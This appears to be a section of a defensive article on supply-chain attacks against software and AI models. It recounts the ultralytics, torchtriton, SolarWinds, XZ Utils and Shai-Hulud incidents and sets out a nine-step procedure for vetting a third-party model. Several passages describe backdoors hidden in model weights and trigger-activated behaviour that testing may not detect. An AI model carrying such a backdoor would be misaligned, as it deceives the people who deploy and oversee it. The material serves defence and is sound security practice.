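Two earlier attacks on AI packages used different routes. The ultralytics package trains and runs the YOLO image models. In December 2024 an attacker sent the project a proposed change whose branch name contained commands, and the project's automated workflow ran them. This let the attacker tamper with stored files that the build system reused, so the project's own pipeline published a version containing a cryptocurrency miner. The developers' first replacement also contained the miner because the stored files were still infected. A few days later the attacker published two more bad versions with a stolen PyPI token. PyPI published an analysis of the attack, and in 2026 it advised projects to avoid automated steps that outsiders can trigger with text of their choice.

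In December 2022, an attacker registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, where it was still unclaimed. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package of that name from PyTorch's own index, but Python's installer preferred the PyPI copy. For five days, people who installed the nightly build on Linux received a program that could copy their login keys and other files. PyTorch renamed its package and registered the new name on PyPI. Organisations with private packages face the same risk, and can avoid it by registering those names publicly or making their installers use only the internal index.

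### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Shai-Hulud

Attackers who broke into SolarWinds put a program on the server that built its Orion network software. When a build began, the program swapped one source file for a malicious version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Attackers can tamper with a model in the same way during training, conversion or compression, and this would be harder to discover because the publisher can rarely repeat a training run exactly.

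The XZ Utils attack came from a trusted maintainer of the compression tool, which is included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. The attacker hid part of the backdoor in binary test files, which reviewers do not read. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Models are even more exposed to this kind of attack, because weights consist entirely of data that reviewers can't read. A volunteer could publish hundreds of safe GGUF conversions and then a malicious one, which people would be less likely to check because of the volunteer's reputation.

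The Shai-Hulud worm spread by stealing the credentials that developers use to publish software. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes how it added malicious code to the packages of developers whose accounts TeamPCP had taken over. When other developers installed those packages, the worm stole their credentials too and used them to infect more packages. Australian police arrested two alleged members of the group in August, but the source code of the worm's third version had been public since May, so other criminals can use it. No such worm is known to have spread through a model hub, but a pickle file or a repository's own Python code could carry one, though a safetensors file could not. The worm would find a publisher's hub token on the victim's machine and upload infected versions of that publisher's models.

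### Lock files and waiting periods

PyPI recommends that organisations pin their packages with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages depend on. The common command `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file because it records versions without hashes.

It also recommends a cooldown, which means the installer ignores any version uploaded in, say, the last three days. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions in March and October. It would also have blocked the version of telnyx, a telephone software package, that TeamPCP infected on 27 March, since PyPI quarantined it after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But three days would not have helped with XZ Utils or SolarWinds, where the malicious code went unnoticed for weeks or months.

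A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. Security companies scan new uploads regardless of their customers' settings, so new packages would still be examined if waiting became widespread. However, some accidental discoveries, like the one at FutureSearch, would be lost.

Waiting also delays bug fixes. After the March attack, FutureSearch began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later installed an old version with a fault that affected its billing, although a fix had been available for three weeks. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, avoid part of this problem by skipping the waiting period for security fixes.

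### Taking in a model, step by step

Suppose a law firm wants to sort contracts with a model that a university laboratory fine-tuned from Qwen. The model's repository contains a pickle checkpoint, a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template. The firm could take in the model through the nine steps below.

| Step | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the publisher | Lookalike names and copied pages | A stolen account, a dishonest publisher, or an honest one with poisoned data |
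| Pin the version | Later changes, and strangers who take over the name | Anything already wrong with that version |
| Scan the files | Known dangerous functions | Functions on no list, and backdoors in the weights |
| Convert to safetensors | Code that runs when someone loads the weights | Backdoors, poisoned templates and dangerous settings |
| Load without credentials or network access | Theft of keys, and connections to an attacker | Code that waits, or that recognises a test machine |
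| Test the behaviour | Poor quality, open bias, and faults that appear after compression | Behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Copy to an internal registry | Deletion or replacement on the hub | An attacker who can write to the registry |
| Record it | A long search for affected systems after a warning | Parent models and data that the publisher left out |
| Watch for withdrawal | Continued use of a model known to be bad | Faults that nobody has found |

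The firm follows the link to the repository from the laboratory's own website. If the laboratory signs its models, the firm verifies the signature against an identity published on that website. It then records the full commit hash and downloads that version once, onto a machine set aside for this purpose. All later steps use this copy, so everyone examines the same files.

The firm should scan files on a disposable machine, because the scanner has to open archives from untrusted sources. The Trivy attack is a reason to distrust the scanner too, so the firm should pin its version, update it deliberately and run it where there are no credentials to steal. A file that the scanner can't read counts as a failure. The firm also has to decide in advance who may overrule a warning, or busy staff will dismiss every warning.

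Converting the checkpoint means loading it, so the firm does this on the same disposable machine, with PyTorch's restricted loader and no network connection. A payload that got through could alter the weights during conversion. Repeating the conversion on a second clean machine, with a different version of the software, gives some protection, since the two conversions should produce identical tensors. The laboratory's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the firm records the hashes of both files. It then deletes the pickle file so that nobody loads it by mistake.

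For the first full load, the firm starts the model in a container with no passwords and no route to the internet or the cloud provider's metadata service. The container does not need to hold any of the firm's contracts yet. With `trust_remote_code` off, the model should load only from the files on disk, so any attempt to contact an outside address is a reason to stop and investigate. The flaw that Pluto Security found in Transformers would have shown up here, because the library would have tried to fetch a program from a second repository.

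The firm then tests the model on invented or already public contracts whose correct category it knows. It should test the exact version it will run, including any compression, and compare the chat template with Qwen's original. It can also run a backdoor scanner like Microsoft's. None of these checks would reliably find a hidden trigger, so the firm should also limit what the model can do. An attacker can do much less with a model that can only assign a category to a document than with an agent that can send email.

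Approved files go into an internal registry, and the firm's servers load models only from there. If the servers can't reach public hubs, this stops an employee from bypassing the earlier steps with one line of Python.

The registry then becomes a target itself. Anyone who can write to it can replace a model on every server that uses it, and staff will trust the replacement because it comes from inside. The firm can give write permission only to the intake system, sign each approved model with a key kept on another machine, and have the servers verify the signature each time they load the model. An intruder who took over the registry could then delete models but not alter them unnoticed. Taking over the intake system would still let an intruder sign anything, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

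The record is a bill of materials that also states who approved the model, what the scanner reported and which systems use it. A good test of such records, suggested by Neely, is whether anyone could say the next day which systems used a compromised component and which keys would have to change.

A named person needs to be responsible for the last step, because the firm may not receive an alert. The CVE list covers flaws in software, and a hub that removes a malicious repository may not tell everyone who has already downloaded it. That person can check regularly whether the repository still exists, whether the laboratory has published a newer version and why, and whether anyone has reported a problem with the Qwen model from which the firm's model was derived. The firm also needs to know in advance how it would sort contracts without the model, or it will be slow to switch the model off.

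Nine steps are too many for a researcher who wants to try twenty models in an afternoon, and if a firm insisted on them, its researchers would probably use personal laptops instead. For experiments, a disposable machine without credentials or sensitive data prevents most of the harm. The full procedure can wait until someone wants to connect a model to real data or other systems.
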